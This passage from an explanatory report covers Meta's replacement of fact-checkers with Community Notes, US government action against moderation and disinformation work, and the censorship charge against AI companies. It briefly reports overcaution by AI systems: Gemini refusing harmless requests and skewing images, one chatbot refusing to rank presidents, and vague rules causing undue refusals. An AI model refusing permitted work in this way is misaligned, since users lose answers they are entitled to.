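Notes also slow a post's spread, but they usually appear late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) uses data on about 40,000 posts on X to estimate how posts with notes would have spread without them. Once a note appeared, a post gained 46% fewer new reposts. The reduction over the post's whole life was only about 11%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a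 median wait of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note, and an average of 65.7 hours.

Most notes never appear. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, found that only about 10% reached helpful status and that the share was falling. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation, issued an opinion titled *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. It cites a finding that users never saw the accurate notes on 74% of the misleading X posts that had attracted them. The board also describes five prominent accounts that spread falsehoods during the 2024 riots in Southport, England. They posted 1,060 times at the height of the riots, and one of those posts received a note.

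The board mentions two possible explanations for the low numbers. A high threshold keeps out weak and partisan notes, as intended, but it also seems to keep out good notes on the most contested subjects. One group told the board that about half of the published notes it studied concerned culture, lifestyle and other light topics, while well-sourced notes on political events often stayed hidden.

Meta's version began slowly. By September 2025 about 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, of which only about 900 (6%) had appeared. A year later Meta had more than 1.4 million contributors, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Meta also said it was now adding notes to twice as many posts a day as the American fact-checkers had labelled.

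Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked for Community Notes on posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. He found them on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about a children's vaccine and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its system is newer than X's and needs time.

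Alexios Mantzarlis helped set up the fact-checking programme in 2016, so he isn't a neutral judge. His test also assumes that AFP chose the posts most in need of correction. Even so, 3% is very low. Meta may well be correcting more posts than before, but they are mostly different posts.

### Mistakes and harmful content

Meta's figures on removals support Zuckerberg better. Kaplan said when he announced the changes that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta reported in its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025 that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half from the previous quarter.

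Some harmful content became slightly more common, as Zuckerberg had said it would. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of what people viewed on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

These amounts are small, but Meta both measures them and writes the content rules. A company that removes fewer posts will usually make fewer wrongful removals, even if its judgement is no better. Insults that the new hate-speech rules permit also no longer count as harmful content, however many people see them.

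Nor do the figures show whether Meta was right to drop the fact-checkers. The mistakes Kaplan described came from Meta's own software and reviewers.

### Whether the fact-checkers were biased

Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Indicator points out that he gave no evidence of bias. The distrust was real, though. In a survey that Wojcik and colleagues cite, about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side.

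Conservatives often argue that platforms are biased against them because platforms have penalised them more often than liberals. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this argument in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. They picked 9,000 Twitter users in October 2020, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. But the Trump group had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, so a rule that ignored politics could have produced unequal suspensions.

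The difference remained when the researchers repeated the analysis with ratings of the sites by politically balanced groups of ordinary Americans, and then by Republicans alone. These checks address the objection that the reasoning is circular if liberal experts decide which news sites count as low-quality.

Other objections are harder to answer. We can't judge whether a particular article was false by its site's general quality. Twitter also suspended tens of thousands of accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the Capitol attack, and those suspensions may have had nothing to do with news links. Although the study shows that unequal penalties don't prove bias, it can't establish that Twitter was fair.

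The study of Twitter suspensions is even less conclusive about Meta's fact-checkers, who suspended nobody. If they were biased, the bias may have been in which claims they chose to check, which the study can't detect.

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes* (2025), Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that contributors had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Liberal fact-checkers cannot easily be blamed for this difference, because a note needs support from people who usually disagree. If Meta's notes follow the same pattern, conservatives will still receive more corrections, but their posts will not lose reach as a result.

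### Why Meta changed course

Cost explains very little of Meta's decision to end the program. The company had reported spending more than $100 million in total to support fact-checking since 2016, and its revenue in 2024 alone was over $160 billion.

Real errors justified changing the automated removals, but they were a poor reason to dismiss the fact-checkers. Meta controlled both the fact-check labels and the reach of labeled posts, so it could have answered Kaplan's charge of censorship by keeping the labels and no longer reducing the posts' reach.

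Zuckerberg probably believed some of what he said. He had given a speech in defence of free expression in 2019, his company had exempted politicians from fact-checking, and he wrote to Jordan before anyone knew who would win the election. But he had also kept the programme for eight years, and in January 2025 he ended it only in the United States.

Fear of the incoming administration fits the date and the choice of country much better. Trump had repeatedly accused Zuckerberg of election interference and in 2024 threatened to send him to prison. Meta also faced a federal antitrust trial that could have forced it to sell Instagram and WhatsApp. *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) reported that Meta's executives had moved quickly after the election to repair their relations with conservatives. Zuckerberg named the "recent elections" as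 a reason for the changes, according to *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025). When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, Trump answered, "Probably, yeah."

Trump had an interest in taking the credit, so his answer isn't proof. Meta also didn't get everything it might have hoped for. Later that January it paid $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended accounts, and the government still took its antitrust case against Meta to trial. Even so, the most likely explanation is that the election decided when Meta acted, and that Zuckerberg, who already found fact-checking a nuisance, needed little persuading.

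If Zuckerberg ended the program because of Trump's threats, he did roughly what he had told Jordan he regretted, changing Facebook's rules under political pressure. This time nobody was likely to sue. Trump had made the threats as a candidate, Meta wasn't complaining, and the fact-checkers would have had to prove that the threats had cost them their contracts. Meta could also drop the fact-checkers easily because they were outsiders. An AI company could end an arrangement with outside safety assessors in the same way.

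### The programme outside the United States

Outside the United States, Meta has renewed many of its fact-checking contracts until the end of 2026 but often pays much less than before, Indicator reports. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries, 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Grants had replaced Meta as their largest source of income on average.

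On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It isn't showing notes to the public there yet, and the fact-checkers are still working. Meta said that once it is confident in the notes, it will publish them and move away from fact-checking, but it gave no date.

In March the Oversight Board had advised Meta to leave countries at war out of Community Notes, and to leave out repressive countries until it could show that it would protect contributors' identities. In its formal reply in June, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta promised to consider the board's criteria but agreed to follow its main recommendation only "in part". The test includes Nicaragua, whose government has jailed and exiled its critics.

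After the Latin American announcement, the Oversight Board urged Meta not to treat Community Notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). One of its reasons is that fact-checkers' articles are among the sources that note-writers on X cite most often, so if Meta's cuts put fact-checkers out of business, Meta's volunteers will have fewer articles to cite.

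Meta has also let some banned users in the United States return. In November 2026, while measles cases were rising, it restored Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. led before he became health secretary (IBTimes UK, *Meta Quietly Restores Once-Banned Anti-Vaccine Group as US Loses Measles-Free Status*, 2026).

### Google's letter to Jordan

Jordan obtained a similar concession from Google, which owns YouTube. In a letter dated 23 September 2025, the company's lawyers told him that Biden officials had pressed it to act against Covid-19 videos that did not break its rules. They called such pressure from any government "unacceptable and wrong". Like Zuckerberg, they said the company had made its own decisions.

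The letter's one new promise was that YouTube would give creators a chance to return if it had banned them for repeatedly breaking Covid-19 or election rules that no longer existed. YouTube had stopped removing false claims of fraud in the 2020 election in June 2023 and had dropped the last of its separate Covid-19 rules in December 2024, so the promise required no rule changes. The lawyers added that YouTube would not give fact-checkers the power to label videos or act against them, which was easy to promise because YouTube had never run a programme like Meta's.

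Google did not promise to restore old channels or say that the government had caused any particular ban. Six days after the letter, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his own suspension. In October it began letting some banned creators apply to open new channels, which start with no subscribers or videos.

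## Federal action against moderation and disinformation work since January 2025

Before 2025 the campaigners' main ally in the federal government was Jim Jordan's committee, which could subpoena a university but couldn't close an office, cancel a research grant or refuse anyone a visa. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency, his officials could do all three without a new law or a lawsuit.

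### The order of 20 January 2025

On the first day of his second term, Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025). In it he stated as fact that the Biden administration had violated Americans' rights, often through "substantial coercive pressure" on social media companies. Seven months earlier, in *Murthy*, the Supreme Court had declined to decide whether the administration had done so.

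Trump told agencies not to use federal resources to unconstitutionally restrict Americans' speech, which the First Amendment already forbids. He also told the attorney general to investigate the government's conduct "over the last 4 years" and recommend remedies. That period covered Biden's term but not the FBI's 2020 meetings with Twitter, which took place during Trump's first term.

The order doesn't mention researchers, grants or any particular office, but Trump described work against "misinformation" as a disguise for censorship, which gave any agency that agreed a reason to stop funding all such work. The Federalist's *A Trump Executive Order Could End The Government-Censorship Complex* (2025) welcomed that prospect. Experts quoted in WBHM's *A White House order claims to end 'censorship.' What does that mean?* feared the administration would punish civil servants and academics who study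 propaganda.

### Closed offices and cancelled grants

Four federal units that dealt with foreign influence or election rumours closed or shrank within about seven months. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and CISA placed on leave staff who had worked on election misinformation. In April the State Department closed the small office that had replaced its Global Engagement Center. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence.

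The campaigners had real grievances against some of these agencies. The FBI, for example, had reported jokes to Twitter. These grievances justify a rule barring agencies from reporting Americans' lawful posts to platforms, but they are a weaker reason to disband whole teams that worked mainly on foreign government propaganda.

The National Science Foundation announced on 18 April 2025 that it would no longer support research meant to combat misinformation if the results could be used against Americans' protected speech. It ended about 400 grants in the first round, but many of them concerned diversity in science, so misinformation research lost far fewer than 400.

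The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, put pressure on platforms, advertisers and media monitors. In February 2025 it asked the public for accounts of "tech censorship" by platforms. In June it let the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic merge on condition that they didn't steer clients' spending away from publishers because of the publishers' politics. It also demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on X. A federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked that demand in August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. By then Media Matters was struggling under several investigations and Elon Musk's lawsuits, according to Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025).

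### How the visa policy grew

In a second order in January 2025, Trump asked the secretary of state and other officials to recommend action against foreigners who undermined Americans' constitutional rights, including free speech. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes what followed in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

The State Department adopted an internal memo on 23 May, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the visa restriction policy five days later. In *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans*, Rubio (2025) complained that foreign officials had taken "flagrant censorship actions" against American companies and residents without authority.

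The policy relies on a law that lets the secretary exclude a foreigner whose entry could seriously harm American foreign policy. Congress generally barred the secretary from using this power to exclude people for beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States. To make an exception, he must personally decide that admitting the person would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest, and then notify four congressional committees. A parallel provision applies the same test to deporting people already living in the country.

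The memo's examples of censorship all involved government power, such as threatening to arrest people for what they do on American platforms, fining the platforms or detaining their employees. The department first used the policy in July, when it revoked the visas of a justice of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, several colleagues and members of their families. It objected to the Brazilian proceedings against former president Jair Bolsonaro.

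On 2 December the department extended the policy to people with no government power, in a cable on H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled workers from abroad. The cable told consular officers to "thoroughly explore" applicants' CVs, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances for work in moderation or fact-checking. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Dept. of State announces expanded screening* (2025) adds that officers had to review family members, and that the list of suspect work included compliance and online safety.

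Techdirt objected that the policy would keep out people whose job had been to stop child sexual abuse material. As written, the policy shouldn't exclude them, because the cable concerned only the censorship of "protected expression", which doesn't include such material. But an officer reading a LinkedIn profile often can't tell which posts a former moderator removed.

Three days after the cable, the European Commission fined X about $140 million under the Digital Services Act for breaking the law's transparency rules. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. On 23 December he barred five Europeans from the country:

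| Person | Position | What the department objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Thierry Breton | Former European commissioner | A 2024 letter warning Musk of penalties if X didn't curb illegal content |
| Imran Ahmed | Head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate | Reports on hate and disinformation, and campaigns aimed at platforms and advertisers |
| Clare Melford | Head of the Global Disinformation Index | Ratings of news sites by their risk of spreading disinformation |
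| Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg | Leaders of HateAid, a German charity | Helping targets of online abuse get posts removed and take legal action |

Ahmed was already a permanent resident of the United States. Rubio had found him deportable on 19 December without telling him in advance. On 25 December, a judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

### The case for barring foreign regulators

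Breton is the administration's best example. He had been one of the most powerful technology regulators in the world. Michigan Public (2025) connects his dispute with Musk to X's broadcast of an interview with Trump, then a presidential candidate. An American who wanted to hear the interview could neither sue Breton under the First Amendment nor vote him out. A visa ban is a mild response to a foreign official who threatens a company over American political speech.

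The X fine is a weaker example because the Commission imposed it for breaking transparency rules. The State Department had also looked into whether European governments were abusing the Digital Services Act, and reportedly found "no evidence" that member states were using the law to censor online content. That finding is awkward for Rubio but doesn't settle the matter, because it concerned member states, while the fine came from the Commission.

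The administration has a much weaker case against the other four, none of whom could fine a company or arrest anyone. Rubio accused all five of organising efforts to "coerce" American platforms. An American news site might well have lost some advertising because of Melford's ratings, and its owner would have had good reason to resent them. But persuading advertisers to go elsewhere is an ordinary form of protest that Americans use against each other. *Trump Bars Global Censorship Agents From Entering US* (Mitchell, 2025) quotes a statement acknowledging that the five people's conduct "may have been legal, and even socially acceptable" in their own countries. Most of what these four did would also have been legal in the United States.

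The French and German governments called the bans unacceptable intimidation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025).

### *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued on 9 March 2026. Researchers founded it in 2022 after Meta demanded that two academics at New York University stop studying disinformation on its service. It has about 500 members in 47 countries, including Ahmed's and Melford's organisations. On 14 July, Judge James Boasberg ruled on the coalition's request for interim relief.

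Boasberg first had to decide what the policy was. The government's lawyers described a narrow visa measure from May, followed by separate decisions about individuals. He found that the measure and the decisions were a single policy, mainly because officials had described them that way. Rubio had based Ahmed's deportation on the objectives of the May announcement, and an under-secretary had told Congress that Ahmed was a target of "our recent 3C sanctions policy", using the department's shorthand for the visa provision.

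#### Why the coalition could sue

The government argued, as it had in *Murthy*, that the plaintiff coalition lacked standing because it has no visa to lose and nobody had ordered its members to stay away from its events.

Boasberg relied on evidence of harm to the coalition itself. The coalition had suspended its events in the United States and split its annual summit between two countries, which cost tens of thousands of dollars extra. Foreign members refused to put their names to its research report, and some asked to be removed from its website. Emma Briant, a British academic at Notre Dame, testified that she was censoring her own writing and hesitating to travel.

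Boasberg then treated the members' withdrawal as a predictable reaction to the government's threats, citing the census case that Justice Alito had used in his *Murthy* dissent. The connection was much easier to show than in *Murthy* because the coalition's members, unlike the platforms in that case, had no independent reason to act as they did. Rubio had also warned others doing the same work to "reverse course", so Boasberg wrote that their reaction was "all but ordered".

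#### Why the policy probably violated the First Amendment

Boasberg concluded that the policy discriminated by viewpoint. Under it, a foreign researcher could lose a visa for wanting platforms to label more falsehoods, but not for wanting them to label fewer. The government can't avoid this problem by calling moderation censorship, because the two sides disagree about whether it is.

Boasberg accepted the administration's main premise, that it may protect Americans from foreign officials who use state power to suppress their speech. He thought the Brazilian case fit that aim and called Breton's a closer call. But because the coalition was challenging the whole policy, he applied the test from *Moody v. NetChoice*, which required it to show that the policy's unconstitutional uses were substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

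At the hearing, the government's lawyer said the policy covered only people involved with a foreign government's censorship, and that someone who merely argued for moderation had "nothing to fear". When Boasberg asked how that applied to the five Europeans, the lawyer said he lacked the full records and that it wouldn't be fair to judge the policy by those cases. Boasberg replied that the department had announced them as examples of the policy and had threatened to add more names.

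This comparison is probably the part of the ruling most open to challenge. Boasberg counted the Brazilian action as one against "a single Brazilian justice", although by his own account it also covered several colleagues and their relatives. If a higher court counted each person, those officials might offset the four private Europeans. The case would then depend on the cable, because it applied to every H-1B applicant with the kind of job it targeted. The government acknowledged that the cable existed but never released it, so Boasberg relied on press reports of its wording.

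The government also argued that courts must defer to the president on immigration. That argument had some recent support from the appeals court above Boasberg. In a June sanctions case (D.C. Circuit 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the First Amendment doesn't cover what foreigners say abroad, and he voted to let the sanctions continue during an appeal. Boasberg's ruling may survive that reasoning because the coalition was asserting its own rights as an American organisation, and because the policy also threatened people already living in the country. Boasberg added that the policy would probably fail even under the lenient test the government wanted, which requires a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason.

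#### What the ruling blocked

Boasberg suspended the policy until the case ends. He used a stay, which temporarily removes a policy's legal force, rather than an injunction ordering officials not to enforce it. Immigration law restricts injunctions against deportation rules, and the Supreme Court held in 2025 that an injunction generally can't protect people outside the lawsuit, but the D.C. Circuit had decided three weeks before Boasberg's ruling that neither limit applies to a stay. The suspension therefore also helps applicants outside the lawsuit, whereas the consent decree that ended *Missouri v. Biden* covers only the plaintiffs.

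The immigration law firm Fragomen says that, in practice, officers can't refuse or revoke a visa because of someone's work in fact-checking, moderation, compliance or trust and safety. They can still use other grounds. Boasberg didn't decide whether the government may exclude or deport any of the five Europeans. He also refused the coalition's request for an order forbidding retaliation against its members, because he thought such an order was too broad for the evidence so far.

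The two sides argued through the autumn about how much the stay covers. On 4 November Boasberg granted the coalition's request to confirm that the stay covers a provision the filings call "paragraph 8". As of mid-November, the Knight First Amendment Institute, which helps represent the coalition, listed no appeal on its case page, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

### Silence and compliance work

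Few trust and safety workers objected publicly to any of this in 2025. Casey Newton, who founded Platformer, waited more than half a year for a leader in the field to resign in protest or criticise the platforms' retreat on the record. None had by July, when he attended the profession's annual conference. The panels there covered fake nude images, age checks and the use of AI in moderation. Charlotte Willner, who runs the field's professional association, told the audience that institutions had proved more fragile than they had imagined, but didn't name a company or a politician.

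Workers who wrote to Newton afterwards gave practical reasons for not speaking out. Besides the threats, they feared losing their jobs and being unable to find another, since the large platforms were cutting staff and had mostly changed their rules in the same direction. Some thought that speaking out would achieve nothing. Chris Roberts, a trust and safety leader, argued that the work can succeed only behind the scenes, where staff can still press their company to protect users. Others thought Newton was blaming subordinates for their executives' decisions. People who respond to a journalist's column aren't a representative sample, but these workers wrote months before the December cable, and most of their reasons would have applied even without the visa policy.

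Much of the work that remained was legal compliance. New child safety laws required platforms to check ages and better detect adults who groom children, and the Digital Services Act required them to assess and audit their risks. Matheus Bevilacqua, who had worked at Uber and Zoom, complained that the field had gone from protecting people to "ticking legal checkboxes". A worker at a large platform disagreed, telling Newton that the older idealism had failed and that the European law at least sets a minimum. That worker has a point about job security, because a company can drop a voluntary programme after an election more easily than it can stop obeying a law.

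Complying with the European law protected foreign workers less than it protected their employers. The December cable listed compliance among the suspect kinds of work, and the administration regards the law as a form of censorship. Until Boasberg's stay, an engineer from India could have been denied an American visa for helping a platform meet its legal duties in Europe.

Organisations were more willing than individuals to object. The International Fact-Checking Network criticised the cable within days, according to VERA Files' *IFCN statement on U.S. visa restrictions targeting fact-checkers* (2025). Poynter, EFF and the Integrity Institute, a group for people who work on platform safety, filed briefs supporting the coalition's lawsuit, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. But the judge's opinion in that lawsuit identifies one of the coalition's witnesses only as "Member A".

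## How the censorship charge reached AI companies

Campaigners had been making the same charge of censorship against AI companies for more than a year when Trump's officials began closing offices and refusing visas. They complained mostly about how chatbots answered political questions, which is an area that AI content policy teams handle.

### Andreessen's essay

Marc Andreessen, an investor who has sat on Facebook's board since 2008, published "Why AI Will Save the World" on 6 June 2023. *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), a podcast from his investment firm, presented the essay as a reply to fears about AI, "both real and imagined". *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) took its headline from the essay's best-known line.

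Andreessen argued from what he had seen on social media, where governments and activists had pressed companies for years to suppress hate speech and misinformation. He wrote that the same disputes were now moving into AI alignment, the effort to make a model act in accordance with human values, and he asked whose values those would be. He accepted that every service has to restrict something, such as child abuse images. But he thought that once a company was able to remove the worst material, officials and pressure groups would keep finding new uses for that ability. In a passage quoted in the House Judiciary Committee's *Biden’s AI plan to censor you revealed* (2024), he also expected AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so whoever set its limits would have more power than any moderator.

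The history of Facebook's Covid-19 rules gives this argument some support, but the argument concerns only what a model may say. In a separate section, Andreessen dismissed the danger that AI might kill people, arguing that a machine has no wants of its own. A reader could agree with everything he wrote about speech and still want developers to test whether a model helps people make pathogens.

Andreessen was less careful four months later in a second manifesto, where he listed "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names for a single "demoralization campaign" against technology (quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023).

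### Gemini's images of people

Google gave the critics their best example in February 2024. Users who asked its Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for America's founding fathers also produced images of people of color. On 22 February Google suspended Gemini's ability to make images of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained the next day that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that a request for a picture of footballers wouldn't produce only one ethnicity, but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that the results were unacceptable. Google began restoring the feature six months later.

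Like Twitter's decision to block the Hunter Biden laptop story, this was a mistake, and the company admitted it. It showed that a few employees' choices about diversity could distort what millions of people saw, and nobody had caught the problem before release. There was no sign that a government had asked for those choices.

### The House Judiciary Committee's inquiry

Jim Jordan's committee, which had subpoenaed Stanford the year before, published its first staff report on AI that same month. The report was about using AI to moderate people's posts. Since 2021 the National Science Foundation had been funding research on online trust through a programme called Track F, and some of the funded teams were building software to help platforms find misinformation. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the foundation had awarded nearly $40 million, including $13 million to three universities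 and a software company. The University of Michigan received $750,000 for a tool called WiseDex.

Jordan's staff had found some embarrassing documents. A Michigan researcher had told the foundation that the tool would help platforms by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". An MIT researcher had described military families, older people and rural communities as especially likely to believe falsehoods. According to the press account that the committee reposted, government officials might end up making moderation decisions for the platforms, but the Michigan pitch, as quoted there, mentions only "someone outside the company". It was also unclear, according to the same account, whether anyone had finished the tools or would adopt them.

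Three Democrats on the House Science Committee called the report an attempt to intimidate scientists and said that researchers, including students, had received death threats (Office of Valerie Foushee, *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting*, 2024). Harriet Hageman, a Republican on the subcommittee that wrote the report, cites it in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI* to support her bill, the Preventing AI Censorship Act.

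The committee's second report, "Censorship's Next Frontier", concerned the staff of AI developers, who had not been involved until then. It came out in December 2024, after Trump had won the election. Jordan's staff argued that the Biden administration had used an executive order, voluntary commitments and federal standards to push developers to build limits on speech into their models. The report called on officials to stay out of companies' decisions about misinformation and bias in algorithms and training data, and to avoid regulation that would give the government leverage over developers.

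The worry about leverage is fair, because an official who persuades a developer to change its training may affect every answer on a subject, while persuading a platform to delete a post affects only that post. The report's weakness is that it treated AI regulation in general as a way to control speech. In the voluntary commitments of July 2023, companies had promised research on bias and discrimination, which conservatives had reason to watch. But they had also promised to test their models for biological and cybersecurity risks, which have much less to do with people's opinions.

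On 13 March 2025 Jordan wrote to sixteen companies: Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. He left out Elon Musk's xAI. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, he asked for all their documents and communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content. The request covered the period up to 20 January 2025, and answers were due by 27 March. He wanted to know whether officials had "coerced or colluded" with the companies, so the employees with the most records to search were those who dealt with Washington and those who wrote the rules for models' answers.

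The House Judiciary Committee's list of its correspondence, *Letters*, records these demands as letters, though some news reports called them subpoenas. A company can ignore a letter, unlike a subpoena, without risking a charge of contempt.

The inquiry seems to have produced little. The committee's list, which runs to July 2026, includes no further letter about Biden officials and AI companies and no request to interview an employee of any of the sixteen companies. The list is incomplete, though, so the committee may have made further demands.

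Jordan later used subpoenas against two AI developers, but his target was European regulators, as it had been when he wrote to Stanford in autumn 2025. In March 2026 he reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that they had to hand over their communications with foreign governments. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) reports that the companies had already produced thousands of documents.

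### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, complained more directly about chatbots' answers. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three put Trump last and one refused to answer. Bailey wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, pointing out that Trump had moved the American embassy to Jerusalem and has Jewish family members.

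In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) described the chatbots as "Factcheck 2.0", a replacement for the fact-checkers that technology companies had recently dropped. He asked for four things:

- whether the company had ever designed or coached its algorithms to disfavour people because of their politics
- whether it had reason to believe that they did so in practice
- all documents about using the AI system to ban, restrict, demote or obscure any input "in order to produce a deliberately curated response"
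- all documents about the reasoning, training data and design that led the chatbot to rank Trump unfavourably

Bailey asked the companies to respond voluntarily within about thirty days. But he also invoked Missouri's consumer protection law and suggested that a company might lose its federal immunity from lawsuits over content if its chatbot gave biased answers.

Missouri Attorney General Bailey's office gave inconsistent accounts of which chatbots had placed Trump last. It told Microsoft that Copilot had, but *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, which announced the letters, names only ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini.

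Bailey's case would be strongest if a company had advertised a neutral chatbot while secretly training it to favour one party, since a state may punish false advertising. A ranking of presidents is poor evidence of that because it is a matter of opinion. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quotes two law professors who thought the companies had a strong legal position. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that *NRA v. Vullo*, the ruling on official threats, protects them even though Bailey has the power to enforce consumer law. The demand was awkward for Bailey because his state had brought *Missouri v. Biden* to stop federal officials from pressing companies in much the same way.

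Evelyn Douek of Stanford warned that the law might not matter much. Letters like these can expose emails in which employees insult conservatives, she said, and a politician can then use those emails to shame the company into changing its policies. The companies also had political reasons to give in quietly. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or didn't reply.

No lawsuit over the rankings seems to have followed. Bailey left that September for a senior job at the FBI.

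### The order on "woke AI"

Two weeks after Bailey's letters, on 23 July 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". At the signing he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). His evidence included the Gemini episode, which he described, without naming Google, as a model changing the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the founding fathers.

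The order (Federal Register, 2025) sets two conditions for federal purchases of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids a model to manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, adds that developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's output, and that the order allows exceptions for national security systems.

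Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market but had a duty not to buy biased ones. This is a better legal position than Bailey's, because a customer can normally decide what to buy. But a developer usually trains one model for everybody, so unless it builds a separate version for the government, a condition on federal purchases also affects the answers private users get. The order also defines neutrality oddly, naming diversity as its example of dogma and giving no conservative example.

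The White House budget office's guidance, issued on 11 December 2025, was milder than Trump's language. Agencies had to write the two principles into their contracts for language models. They also had to obtain, at minimum, the developer's acceptable use policy, documents describing the model and its limits, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies that wanted more could ask about the instructions given to the model, how the developer had trained it, and how it had scored on tests for bias. The guidance discouraged agencies from demanding trade secrets such as the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

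So the order gave content policy staff more paperwork and a reason to run political bias tests. It did not require companies to dismiss anyone, and a developer could ignore it if it sold nothing to the government, though few large developers were in that position. Platformer noted in July 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had each just won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Seven months later the Pentagon was calling Anthropic "woke" in a dispute about the military use of its models.

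### What the developers changed

Chatbots had become more willing to discuss politics before the order, and to some extent before Jordan's letters. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, first tested six chatbots in February 2024 and found that broad and vague rules often led to undue restrictions. When they updated the work in April 2025, some models had become more open. The letters were less than three weeks old by then, so they are unlikely to have been the cause. Possible causes include Trump's election victory and commercial incentives, since users dislike being refused.

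In February 2025, OpenAI rewrote the public guidelines for its models to give more weight to "intellectual freedom", and denied that it was trying to please the new administration. In October it published a test of political bias. Its staff wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's anger, giving political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of bias.

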